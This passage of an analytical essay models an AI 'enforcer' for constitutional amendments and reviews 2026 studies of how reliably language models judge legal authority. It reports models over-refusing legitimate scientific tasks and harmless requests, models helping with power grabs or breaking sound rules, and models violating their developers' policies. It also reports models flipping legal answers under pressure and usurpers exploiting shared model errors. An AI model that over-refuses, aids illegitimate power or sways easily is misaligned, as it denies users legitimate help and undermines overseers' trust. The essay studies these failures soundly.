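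Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, replies that the past amendment rate is an earlier value of the study's outcome variable, not a measure of culture. Including it in the model overstates its importance and understates that of the rules. He also objects to counting trivial and major amendments equally, and to including dictatorships, where the constitution may have no effect on what happens. His study covers 94 democracies and weights amendments by their significance. He finds that major amendments are rare where the rules are rigid. Flexible rules make major amendments possible, but some countries with flexible rules still don't pass them.

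Tsebelis's objection to the measure seems right, but Ginsburg and Melton are also right that nobody can tell how a rule will work just by reading it. Contiades and Fotiadou give the example of Greece, which requires a general election between the two parliamentary stages of an amendment. The election was supposed to give voters a bigger role, but they vote on other issues, so in practice it mainly adds delay.

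This dispute matters less for an enforcer because all of these studies concern the difficulty of winning the required votes, whereas a false rejection happens after a country has already won them. A culture that favours amendment can help an assembly reach a two-thirds majority, but it can't help the assembly prove to a machine that the vote took place. The studies support the claim that blocked change can put pressure on a constitution, but they can't show how much harm a β of 17 or 48 percent would do.

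One objection to the case against false rejection is that replacing a constitution has often served usurpers. Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Elkins and colleagues also cite Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, who could not get amendments through hostile legislatures and oversaw new constitutions that extended the presidential term. An enforcer that recognised only lawful amendments would have resisted all three replacements. Replacements also tend to change much more than amendments. Across 92 features of the text, the correlation between a new constitution and the old one is 0.53, compared with 0.98 for a constitution before and after a year of amendments. Closing off replacement therefore prevents some very large unlawful changes as well as some good ones.

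This reply shows that an enforcer might be worth having, but it does not justify a high β. If a country gives up replacement to stop the next Vargas, it depends more on being able to amend its constitution. A false acceptance would also be harder to undo, since the force that keeps a bad rule in place would also keep a usurper in place. Evidence from governments run by people therefore probably understates how long both errors would last. That evidence doesn't show which error an enforcer would prolong more, so it can't settle the cost ratio.

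### Voting again in Pennsylvania

After a false rejection the assembly can vote again, but Pennsylvania's experience suggests that this can be harder than it sounds.

In 2018 a grand jury identified more than 1,000 children whom Catholic priests in Pennsylvania had abused. Church leaders had hidden the abuse for so long that almost every case was too old to prosecute. The grand jury recommended a two-year window for victims to sue even if their deadline had passed. Legislators proposed creating the window by amending the state constitution, which requires both chambers to pass the same text in two consecutive legislative sessions before the voters decide. Each time the chambers pass the proposal, the state must advertise it in two newspapers in every county, in each of the three months before the election.

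The House passed the amendment in 2019 by 177 votes to 15 and the Senate by 42 to 6, according to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania Childhood Sexual Abuse Retroactive Lawsuits for Two-Year Period Amendment (2021)*. In the next session the House passed it again, by 187 to 15, and Butler Eagle's *Child sexual abuse suit 'window' moves near referendum* reported that it needed only a Senate vote to reach the May ballot. On 1 February 2021, the Department of State announced that it had never placed the 2020 advertisements. The process had to start again, and the head of the department resigned.

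The Pennsylvania Office of State Inspector General interviewed 22 people, searched 227 gigabytes of files and found no evidence that the failure was deliberate. Its report, *Department of State's Failure to Meet its Constitutional Mandate* (2021), describes a department with no written procedure for tracking amendments and no executive in charge of them. The department relied on one office to tell senior staff that an amendment had passed, and the report identifies this step as the single point of failure.

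An enforcer would have been right to refuse the amendment, because the voters had not yet voted and the Pennsylvania Code describes a failure to advertise in strict compliance with the constitution as "fatal to the amendment process". The advertisements also had a purpose, which was to let the public vet the amendment. Some legislators wanted to use an emergency procedure that skips the second session, but the Senate declined, and its majority leader said that this would not properly vet the matter with the public. Although this was not a false rejection, it shows what starting again involves, and an assembly would have to go through the same process after a false rejection.

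The restart meant that voters could not decide until 2023 at the earliest. The legislature passed the amendment again in the 2021–22 session and needed to pass it once more in the next. Spotlight PA (2024) warned that if the legislature did not act by 30 November 2024, the process would restart again and the earliest possible vote would be in 2027. The legislature did not pass it in time. In June 2025 the House passed both a new amendment and an ordinary bill that would create the same window (Hall, 2026, *Victims, advocates urge action on lookback window for abuse victims in Pa*). As of October 2026, the Senate had passed neither (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026, *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session*). An amendment that starts again in the 2027–28 session can't reach the voters before 2029 unless the legislature declares an emergency.

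The missed advertisements caused only part of this delay. Caruso and colleagues also blame well-funded lobbying and partisan fighting, and Senate Republicans have tried to tie the window to an amendment requiring voters to show identification. Some supporters don't regret the error. Marci Hamilton, a law professor who has represented abuse victims, told legislators in April 2026 that the officials responsible "did us a favor" in some ways. She thinks opponents could spend $9 million to defeat an amendment at the polls, and she would rather have the ordinary bill.

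Still, in early 2021 the proposal needed only one more Senate vote to reach the ballot, and the Senate had last passed it by 42 to 6. Five years later the Senate would not bring it to a vote. If an enforcer wrongly rejects an assembly's amendment, the majority for it might likewise be gone by the time the assembly can try again, or members might now want something in return.

### What happens over many attempts

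Both error rates describe a single decision, but usurpers and assemblies can try more than once. Suppose an enforcer has an α of 2.1 percent, as in the earlier example with a separation of 3 and a prior of 80 percent. The chance that it accepts at least one of 40 fakes is 1 − 0.979⁴⁰, or about 57 percent. With the α of 0.15 percent from the example with a 20 percent prior, that chance is about 6 percent, rising to about 45 percent for 400 fakes. When one success is enough to rewrite the amendment rule, designers should care more about these cumulative figures than about α itself.

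Making the enforcer stricter would lower the cumulative risk, but it would also reject many more genuine amendments. To keep the chance of any success in 40 attempts to 1 percent, α would have to be about 0.025 percent. At a separation of 3, β would then be about 68 percent. Designers could instead limit the number of certificates the enforcer examines each year, but a usurper could use up the allowance with fakes and shut out a genuine amendment.

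Trying again also helps a lawful majority, if its attempts are independent. With a β of 48 percent, a genuine amendment fails three times in a row with probability 0.48³, or about 11 percent. In Pennsylvania, starting again takes at least one two-year session, so three attempts would take years, but most genuine amendments would eventually be accepted.

Suppose the enforcer rejected the amendment because the clerk's office records votes in a format that the enforcer distrusts. The second and third certificates will have the same defect. If every false rejection has a lasting cause like this, the chance of failing three times, or even thirty, is still 48 percent. The first rejection already locks out that amendment, and if the defect affects every certificate from that office, the whole country is locked out of amending its constitution.

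Real cases would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 24 percent of genuine amendments have a lasting flaw that always leads to rejection, and the enforcer rejects the others at random often enough to bring β to 48 percent. After three attempts, about 26 percent would still have failed, nearly all because of the lasting flaw. Further votes would hardly help. The enforcer would have to give its reasons for refusing, and the assembly would have to be able to act on them without first passing an amendment.

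The 57 percent figure for usurpers also assumes independent attempts. A usurper who sends the same fake 40 times to an enforcer that always gives the same answer to the same evidence has in effect made only one attempt. But usurpers can vary their methods, forging the seal one year and bribing the district counters the next. A lawful assembly has to use the clerk, seal and counting procedure that the law prescribes, so its attempts are likely to resemble one another. Repetition will therefore tend to help usurpers more than it helps majorities. This is a reason to reduce lasting flaws and to make sure that one success does not give a usurper control of the amendment rule. It does not justify a higher threshold, which would reject more of the genuine amendments that have no other way through.

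### External costs and decision costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed a similar trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. If a few members can decide for everyone, the others risk being harmed by those decisions. Buchanan and Tullock call this expected harm "external costs". External costs fall as the required share of members rises, and reach zero when everyone has to agree, because anyone can then veto a harmful decision. Decision costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement, rise with the required share. They rise steeply near unanimity, when each remaining member can hold out for a better deal. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. It will be stricter for decisions that could do people great harm, which is one reason to make constitutions harder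 to change than ordinary laws.

False acceptance resembles Buchanan and Tullock's external costs, because people must live with a change they did not agree to. False rejection resembles their decision costs, because it makes change slower and more laborious. But Buchanan and Tullock were choosing how many people must agree, whereas the enforcer's threshold sets how sure it must be that enough people agreed. A constitution with an enforcer needs both thresholds, and each affects the other.

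Suppose the drafters chose a two-thirds majority because it minimised the total cost, and the country then installs an enforcer with a β of 48 percent. If attempts are independent, each successful amendment takes an average of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, campaigns. This nearly doubles the decision costs, so the drafters might now prefer a smaller majority. But if the enforcer's flaws are lasting, a smaller majority would not help, because the enforcer would keep rejecting the same amendments however many people voted for them.

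The enforcer also undermines the protection of a strict voting rule. Without forgery, a unanimity rule lets any member block a harmful change, but if α is above zero, a usurper can impose one without winning a single vote. Raising the required majority from two thirds to nine tenths doesn't prevent this, because the usurper can forge a certificate showing nine tenths in favour.

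## How reliably current AI systems judge legal authority

So far, α and β have come from a chosen threshold and an assumed separation. An enforcer built today would probably use a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read the certificate and the records. The enforcer's real error rates would depend on how well that model can tell lawful authority from unlawful. Several groups tested something close to this ability in 2026, but none of the tests below gave a model a mix of genuine and fake amendments and counted its mistakes. The results can't be used to estimate α or β for the president's certificate, but they give some idea of which mistakes to expect.

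### Rules from an illegitimate authority

The closest test concerns rules rather than amendments. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to write 1,290 short messages in which a user asks for help breaking a rule. Some of the rules are sound, while others are defective, for instance because the issuing body seized power illegitimately or exceeded its jurisdiction. The researchers sent the messages to 18 configurations of current models, and another model sorted the replies by whether they helped. Two human reviewers agreed closely with its sorting.

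The models helped users break sound rules in 4.2 percent of cases and rules from an illegitimate authority in 32.9 percent. Treating a usurper's rule as binding resembles a false acceptance, and treating a lawful rule as void resembles a false rejection. The table shows the results in these terms, along with the separation that each pair of error rates would imply in the bell-curve model.

| | Declined to help against a defective rule (like α) | Helped against a sound rule (like β) | Implied separation |
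|---|---|---|---|
| All models, illegitimate authority only | 67.1% | 4.2% | 1.3 |
| All models, every kind of defect | 75.4% | 4.2% | 1.0 |
| Grok 4, every kind of defect | 42.0% | 33.5% | 0.6 |

These separations are far below the 3 assumed in the earlier examples. xAI's Grok 4 looks best if one counts only the defective rules it helped users break, but it also helped them break a third of the sound ones, so it was mostly just more permissive.

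A model that only had to judge whether a rule was valid might do better than the table suggests, because a model can refuse to help someone break a rule without judging the rule valid. The models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5 percent of the defective cases, and often refused anyway. Many of the requests also called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, which is a separate reason to refuse, although the models still refused 59.6 percent of the requests that did not.

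In other ways the test was easier than an enforcer's job. The researchers threw out any message whose defect a reasonable person might dispute, and any that lacked enough information to settle the matter. The user's account was in effect always complete and true, whereas an enforcer may have to judge a forged certificate without being told that it is forged.

### Requests to seize power

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios modelled on the methods of past authoritarians. One was a request for a court reform that would end judicial independence while appearing to modernise the courts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent. Models generally complied more often when the wording made the purpose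 less obvious.

This measures only one of the two errors, because Hall gives no refusal rate for harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. GPT-5.4's family also refused about nine in ten of the requests to break defective rules in *Blind Refusal*, so GPT-5.4's perfect record against would-be dictators may be due in large part to general caution. Claude was among the better models at telling defective rules from sound ones, so its record is stronger evidence that it recognised what it was refusing.

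Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of Claude Opus 4.8, includes these scenarios under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". The newer model did better on them. According to the newsletter, Anthropic also uses the scenarios in training, so the improvement is harder to interpret. A model can improve on cases it has practised without improving on unfamiliar ones. Hall therefore wants to write more scenarios and keep them secret.

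Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) did include comparison cases in *PowerBench*, which sent 576 requests about power to 24 models, half American and half Chinese. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests from users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone else, and 23.6 percent from users who wanted to take it from others. They refused 13.8 percent of the requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 percent of those to take it from a whole society.

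Models do respond to how much is at stake, but this is not quite the skill an enforcer needs. None of the requests mentions illegal means, so helping with one is not necessarily an error, and refusing may be. Genuine constitutional amendments also shift power across a whole society, so an enforcer that grew suspicious for that reason alone would reject more genuine amendments along with the fakes.

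The same study suggests that models differ in strictness, or where they put the cutoff, at least as much as in discernment. The models that refused the most power grabs also tended to refuse the most control requests, which covered topics such as dark fiction and shifted nobody's power. The rank correlation between any two kinds of request was between 0.61 and 0.88.

*ABench* (2026), a test of models' values, includes a case closer to constitutional law. A governor wants people in border counties to pass a national security check before they can vote, and asks a police captain to support the plan. Most models missed that the plan violated the constitutional right to vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best. The prompt told the models to argue that the checks were necessary, so they may have missed the violation because they were following instructions, not because they didn't know the law. That would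 still be a problem in an enforcer, because officials with an interest in the result will also tell it what to conclude.

### The same question in different words

Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide two cases that had recently come before the United States Supreme Court. One was *Dobbs*, on abortion, and the other was *Students for Fair Admissions*, on the use of race in university admissions. They put each question in four ways:

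- with no instruction about how to interpret the constitution
- as a liberal judge who reads the constitution in the light of present-day values
- as an originalist, who asks what the words meant to the public when the country adopted them
- as an originalist again, but with a longer description saying that the original meaning is often unclear and that precedent can help fill the gaps

The two models gave the same answers to all eight prompts. With no method specified, they followed the precedents of the time, which protected abortion and allowed universities to consider race. The short originalist instruction reversed both results. The longer description reversed the abortion result again, although it described the same school of thought. The article's text and table give different results for the longer description in the admissions case. Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments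 to each answer and asked them to reconsider. Both models changed their answers to all eight prompts.

Coan and Surden call this an illustration, not a robust experiment. They did not run the prompts hundreds of times, and much stronger models have since replaced the two they tested. They also chose questions on which judges disagree bitterly. These cases most resemble one of the enforcer's three questions, whether the power to amend covers a particular change. Checking whether two thirds of the assembly voted for the repeal requires much less interpretation, and Coan and Surden think models might eventually help courts with constitutional questions that have clear answers.

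Models can disagree about even a simple-looking text. The Third Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids quartering soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) asked ChatGPT and Claude whether this would stop a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT said it would not, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude said the amendment covered any government official. Anyone who picks a model for the enforcer therefore also picks a way of reading the constitution, possibly without knowing it.

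A fixed acceptance threshold assumes that the enforcer will assign the same probability whenever it sees the same evidence. Suppose it puts the probability that the repeal is valid at 97 percent when it reads the president's brief last, and at 90 percent when it reads the opposition's last. With a 95 percent threshold, whether it accepts the repeal, and therefore who governs, depends on the order in which it reads the briefs.

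The bell-curve model gives a rough idea of the damage. In the earlier example, with a separation of 3, a prior of 80 percent and a cost ratio of 20, α was 2.1 percent and β was 17 percent. If accidents of wording add random noise as large as the existing spread in the scores, the separation falls to about 2.1. Even after the cutoff is adjusted for the noise, α rises to 3.4 percent and β to 38 percent. Deliberate wording is worse. A usurper who could word fakes so that each scored one standard deviation higher would raise α from 2.1 to 15 percent.

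Coan and Surden advise judges to ask a model the same question in several ways and compare the answers. An enforcer could do this automatically. Averaging the answers to four wordings would bring the separation back up to about 2.7 if their noise is independent, but it would not help much if one side had written all four.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency by changing only the country in a political request. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. They were also more reluctant to help organise collective action than to help with criticism, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. The study could not determine whether regulation, training data or something else caused this. But a domestic model used to enforce a state's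 constitution might be less even-handed about that constitution than about any other.

When Martorell and colleagues changed the language, the results averaged over all the models differed little. But individual models were noticeably stricter in some languages than in others, and which languages these were varied by model. In a republic with two official languages, the clerk's choice of language could affect whether the enforcer accepts the certificate.

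### What a stated probability is worth

The threshold formula requires a probability, which a language model will give if asked. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 95 percent of the amendments it rates as 95 percent likely to be genuine should be genuine.

Suppose a model assigns a 99 percent probability of being genuine to many amendments, but only 90 percent of them are. The enforcer accepts them all because its designers required only 95 percent certainty. If a false acceptance does 20 units of harm and a false rejection does 1, accepting one of these amendments does an expected harm of 0.10 × 20, or 2, while rejecting it does an expected harm of 0.90 × 1, or 0.9. By following its rule, the enforcer does more than twice as much expected harm as it would by rejecting them. Raising the threshold to 98 percent would change nothing,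 because the model's estimates would still exceed it.

If the enforcer's designers knew that the model was right only 90 percent of the time when it reported 99 percent confidence, they could treat each 99 as a 90. To find out, they would need to test it on cases that others had already settled. The United States has adopted 27 amendments. If the designers tested the model on that many decisions, a model with 90 percent accuracy would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting them all right, and one with 95 percent accuracy would have a 25 percent chance. They could collect far more cases from ordinary contract disputes or planning appeals, but a model that is well calibrated on those might still be overconfident about a disputed change of government.

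A calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. If half of all claimed amendments were genuine, a model that gave every one a probability of 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the enforcer distinguish genuine amendments from false ones. The enforcer needs separation to do that, and calibration to decide how high a probability to require before accepting an amendment.

The Neyman–Pearson cap partly avoids this problem. It sets the cutoff by ranking the scores of known fakes, so a score of 99 doesn't have to mean a 99 percent chance that an amendment is genuine, as long as genuine amendments tend to score higher than fakes. The designers would still need the thousands of realistic fakes. None of the tests described above can supply these scores, because they record whether a model helped, refused or answered yes or no, not how sure it was.

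### Safety filters

AI companies already operate something like an automated enforcer. Their models, and the separate filters that screen requests, have to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Letting a harmful request through resembles a false acceptance, and refusing a harmless one resembles a false rejection. The companies measure both errors over far more cases than any constitution will produce.

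Safer models have tended to refuse more harmless requests. Pattison and colleagues cite a study of 32 models in which the correlation between a model's safety score and its rate of refusing harmless requests was 0.89. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe responses to 2.73 percent of harmful requests and Opus 4.1 to 1.24 percent. In Anthropic's later tests, Opus 4.5 gave unsafe responses to only 0.22 percent, but it refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests, compared with 0.13 percent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 percent for the smaller Sonnet 4.5.

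Even so, these rates are very low. An α of 0.22 percent and a β of 0.23 percent would correspond to a separation of about 5.7, much larger than any of the tests of legitimacy suggest.

Later models show both ways of changing the error rates, moving the cutoff and getting better at telling requests apart. On tests of computer misuse, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, which is what a stricter cutoff would do. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leaned the other way, rarely refusing harmless requests but responding undesirably to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Opus 5 kept a high rate of safe responses, and its rate of refusing harmless requests was among the lowest of any recent model. Changing the cutoff alone can't do that, so Opus 5 must be better at telling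 the two kinds of request apart. This is the best evidence here that an enforcer's designers would not face a fixed tradeoff between false acceptance and false rejection.

But a low error rate on one set of cases may be a poor guide to the error rate on another. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes outside testers who ran Claude Fable 5 on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The model refused about 35 percent of the tasks because its filters mistook science questions for attempts at cyberattacks or biological weapons, which difficult but legitimate scientific work can resemble. Fable 5 had stricter filters than Opus 4.5, so the comparison with 0.23 percent isn't exact, but the size of the gap suggests that the choice of cases matters a great deal. Similarly, an enforcer might handle routine amendments about road taxes almost perfectly and still reject a genuine amendment that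 a country passes during an emergency, with half the assembly voting by video.

Anthropic later adjusted the filters, and Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic was able to make this correction because people outside the system noticed the mistakes and the company could change the filters. An enforcer whose own rules can change only by amendment might have to approve its own correction.

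### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it also calls a constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under this document, Claude should refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. The document compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. According to Martorell and colleagues, OpenAI states that its models should not help erode civic participation.

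A model may not follow these instructions. Hall found that models often violated their companies' stated policies. Even a model that fully accepted the instructions would have to determine what was "illegitimate". Helping the president stay in office is lawful if the repeal of the term limit is genuine, but it concentrates power illegitimately if the repeal is forged, so the model would still have to decide whether to believe the certificate.

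Anthropic's constitution might not cover an enforcer. The company wrote it for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. It told *TIME* that models for the United States military would not necessarily be trained on the same document. An enforcer that controlled a state's army would also be specialised, so its designers could not assume that the public models' instructions or test results applied to it.

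## Several checks, and attackers who know them

Besides having one model read one certificate, an enforcer could look for the repeal in the assembly's roll-call record, the districts' vote counts, and a court's confirmation that the procedure was valid. An amendment either passes or fails each check, and each check has its own α and β.

Suppose each check passes 5 percent of fakes and fails 10 percent of genuine amendments, and the checks err independently. If the enforcer requires all three, a fake gets through only when all three err, with a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. But a genuine amendment also has to pass all three, and it does so only 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of the time. The table compares this rule with the alternatives. The last two columns give the expected harm per 100 claimed amendments, counting each false rejection as 1 and each false acceptance as 20.

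| Rule | α | β | Harm if the prior is 80% | Harm if the prior is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5% | 10% | 28 | 82 |
| All three | 0.0125% | 27% | 22 | 6 |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | 5 | 12 |
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.1% | 57 | 228 |

Requiring an amendment to pass two of three checks produces fewer false acceptances and fewer false rejections than a single check, because three checks supply more evidence than one. A single check with these error rates has a separation of about 2.9, and the two-of-three rule performs like a check with a separation of about 4.4.

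How many of the three checks an amendment should have to pass depends on the prior probability that it is genuine. A genuine amendment is 18 times as likely as a fake to pass a check (90 percent against 5) and about a tenth as likely to fail one (10 percent against 95), so two passes and a fail give a likelihood ratio of about 34. If accepting a fake is 20 times as bad as rejecting a genuine amendment, an enforcer with an 80 percent prior needs a ratio of only 5 to accept, so two passes are enough. With a 20 percent prior it needs 80, so it should require all three.

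In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed the same choice for firms deciding which projects to fund. A hierarchy funds a project only if every level in turn approves it, a polyarchy funds it as soon as any one evaluator approves it, and a committee funds it if enough members do. Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority is best when each member is equally prone to both errors and a project picked at random would break even. If bad projects are more common or more damaging, and members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, the committee should require more than a simple majority.

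They also consider the effort that evaluation takes. A hierarchy saves effort because a rejected project goes no further, but it takes the longest to approve anything. In the term-limit case, if the court waits for the district counts before it starts work, it might confirm the repeal after noon, when the agencies have already dropped a lawful president.

Their evaluators report only yes or no, because sharing everything they know would be impractical. An enforcer could instead record how strongly each check supports the amendment and add up the scores. Three independent scores, each with a separation of 2.9, combine into one score with a separation of about 5.1. With the 80 percent prior, this would reduce α from 0.7 to 0.2 percent and β from 2.8 to 1.3 percent.

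A majority of nine independent checks would do better still, with an α of about 0.003 percent and a β of about 0.09 percent. Sah and Stiglitz note that errors would disappear with unlimited evaluators, and that only expense prevents this. A state could probably afford nine checks on a constitutional amendment, but it would have trouble finding nine that were independent.

### One compromise that fools every check

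Suppose the clerk's office writes up the roll call, collates the district counts and prepares the file that the court reads. Anyone who controls that office can make all three checks pass. If this happens with 1 percent of fakes, α can't fall below 1 percent under any of the rules. Even when the enforcer requires all three checks to pass, α is 1.01 percent, about 80 times what it would be if the checks were independent.

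The shared weakness does more damage than its 1 percent error rate suggests. It reduces the likelihood ratio from three passes to about 72, compared with 18³, or 5,832, if the checks were independent. An enforcer that has a 20 percent prior and treats a false acceptance as 20 times as bad as a false rejection needs a ratio of 80, so it should reject every amendment, even those that pass all three checks. This is lockout, for the same reason as when the enforcer recognised only the clerk's seal. Sah and Stiglitz exclude this case by assuming that some rule always does better than rejecting everything.

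With an 80 percent prior the enforcer can keep working, but the expected harm under the two-of-three rule rises from about 5 to 9. A fourth check would hardly help if it also relied on the clerk's file. Giving the existing checks separate sources would help more. For instance, each polling station could publish its own count on the night of the vote, and the court could question members of the assembly directly.

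A genuine amendment can also fail several checks for the same reason. In Pennsylvania, the whole process depended on one office telling senior staff that an amendment had passed. If a failure at a single point like this made 5 percent of genuine amendments fail all three checks, β under the two-of-three rule would rise from 2.8 to 7.7 percent. Even an enforcer that required an amendment to pass only one check would reject at least 5 percent of genuine amendments.

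### Majority votes among AI systems

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes using many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds to keep an institution's values from drifting. Each system would judge a question independently, and the institution would follow the majority. The paper offers this as a remedy for drift that is "effectively random", and it should work for random errors. If one copy in ten misjudges a certificate because of the order in which it read the briefs, the majority will outvote it.

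Extra copies do not protect against a forged district count, because they all read the same count. The paper recognises this limit when it discusses hardware. Error correction can rely on small faults being independent, but a meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits together. Scattering copies across five continents protects an institution from meteors but not from a forged count.

The paper also suggests giving each copy a different summary of the evidence. This would help if one summary were misleading, but not if the underlying records were false.

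Current models share many errors even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies Sah and Stiglitz's framework to 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, such as deciding whether evidence supported a claim or whether a program was correct. A model asked again nearly always made the same mistakes, so a majority of three of its answers was hardly better than one. Between open-weight models from different families, the correlation between errors averaged about 0.58 on cases the models should have approved and 0.60 on cases they should have rejected.

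In Li and Hai's simplest model, correlation puts a floor under the error rate of a majority vote. If each voter errs at a rate e, below one half, and the correlation is ρ, then with unlimited voters the majority still errs at a rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose each model has an α of 5 percent and a β of 10 percent, as the checks did. With Li and Hai's average correlations, an unlimited panel of models would still accept about 1.7 percent of fakes and reject about 4.6 percent of genuine amendments. Three independent checks under the two-of-three rule do better on both.

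Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can also be weaker evidence than slightly divided approval if the models' errors are more closely correlated on bad cases than on good ones. For example, every model might approve a skilful forgery, while one or two might reject a genuine amendment because of ordinary clerical flaws.

Their results do support choosing the voting rule according to how bad each kind of error is. Choosing the required number of votes this way reduced the loss from 60.25 under a simple majority to 52.50, even though the calculation wrongly assumed that the checks' errors were independent. Accounting for the correlations reduced it only a little further, to 50.77. Designers who can't measure how their checks' errors are correlated could still get most of the benefit on tasks like these.

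A panel of judges may not do better than its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel has the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

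The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On another set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7 percent of the time and its best member 84.2 percent. When all nine members agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of these errors are defensible readings. A roll call should be less ambiguous. A panel's members can also differ widely in ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions, and their scores ranged from 57.7 percent to 90.5 percent. A simple majority vote would count the weakest of these models as heavily as the strongest.

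The test most like the enforcer's job comes from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and someone must then rule on what happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models on 1,189 prediction-market questions, about a third of them on politics or elections. All three models received the same search results. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 percent for the best single model.

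When Kota let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, accuracy fell to about 76 percent, below that of any model alone. Kota attributes this to confident models talking others out of correct answers. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that copies should discuss hard cases with one another, and this result is a reason for collecting their votes before they do. Kota's models were fairly weak by current standards, so stronger ones might argue more productively.

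Models' errors won't necessarily become more independent as the models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when different companies had built them.

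Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had picked interviewees at random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, so this isn't an error rate. But it suggests that shared errors could lead an enforcer to block some lawful majorities even if it accepted any amendment that at least one of 20 models approved.

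None of these experiments included an attacker. A usurper would look for mistakes the models share and design the forgery to exploit them.

### What a known standard encourages

The arithmetic so far treats fakes as if they arrived by chance. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) argues that a legal standard should be judged largely by its effect on what people do before they reach court. A standard that makes punishment easier deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages lawful acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. For example, a doctor who fears a mistaken malpractice verdict may turn away high-risk patients.

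For an enforcer, a stricter standard of proof has the reverse effect, because claimants need proof to get what they want, not to punish somebody else. A stricter standard deters more usurpers, but it also discourages more lawful amenders. Before they start a campaign that might take years, reformers will ask how likely the enforcer is to recognise their victory.

Chilling can also make a count of errors misleading. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) shows that requiring stronger evidence for punishment can increase the number of people whom courts punish by mistake. Each innocent person is safer, but more people are willing to act, so more of them end up in court. Suppose 20 lawful campaigns in a century bring amendments to an enforcer with a β of 31 percent. It wrongly rejects about six and accepts 14. A stricter enforcer, with a β of 48 percent, deters half the campaigns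 from starting. It wrongly rejects about five of the remaining ten and accepts the other five. A count of wrongful rejections would therefore favor the stricter enforcer, even though it accepts far fewer lawful amendments.

Kaplow also finds that it is generally best to raise penalties and the standard of proof together, because deterrence stays the same while fewer innocent people have reason to worry. A country with an enforcer could do the equivalent by punishing forgery severely and accepting amendments on somewhat weaker evidence. This would deter a clerk who might be tempted to sell the seal, but it would do less to deter the president, who faces punishment only if the forgery fails. The penalty would also have to depend on separate proof of forgery, since an enforcer with a β of 17 percent rejects about one genuine amendment in six, and people shouldn't be imprisoned for submitting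 a genuine amendment.

A usurper who knows the standard also knows how much evidence to fabricate. Suppose it costs 1 unit of money and risk to falsify the roll call, 5 to falsify the district counts and 20 to corrupt the court. If any one check is enough, the usurper falsifies the roll call at a cost of 1. The cost rises to 6 under the two-of-three rule and 26 under the all-three rule. The two-of-three rule, which looked good when errors were random, lets an attacker skip the most expensive check. Its real α is then the share of usurpers who can afford 6 units, and designers can't measure that share by testing the enforcer on old cases.

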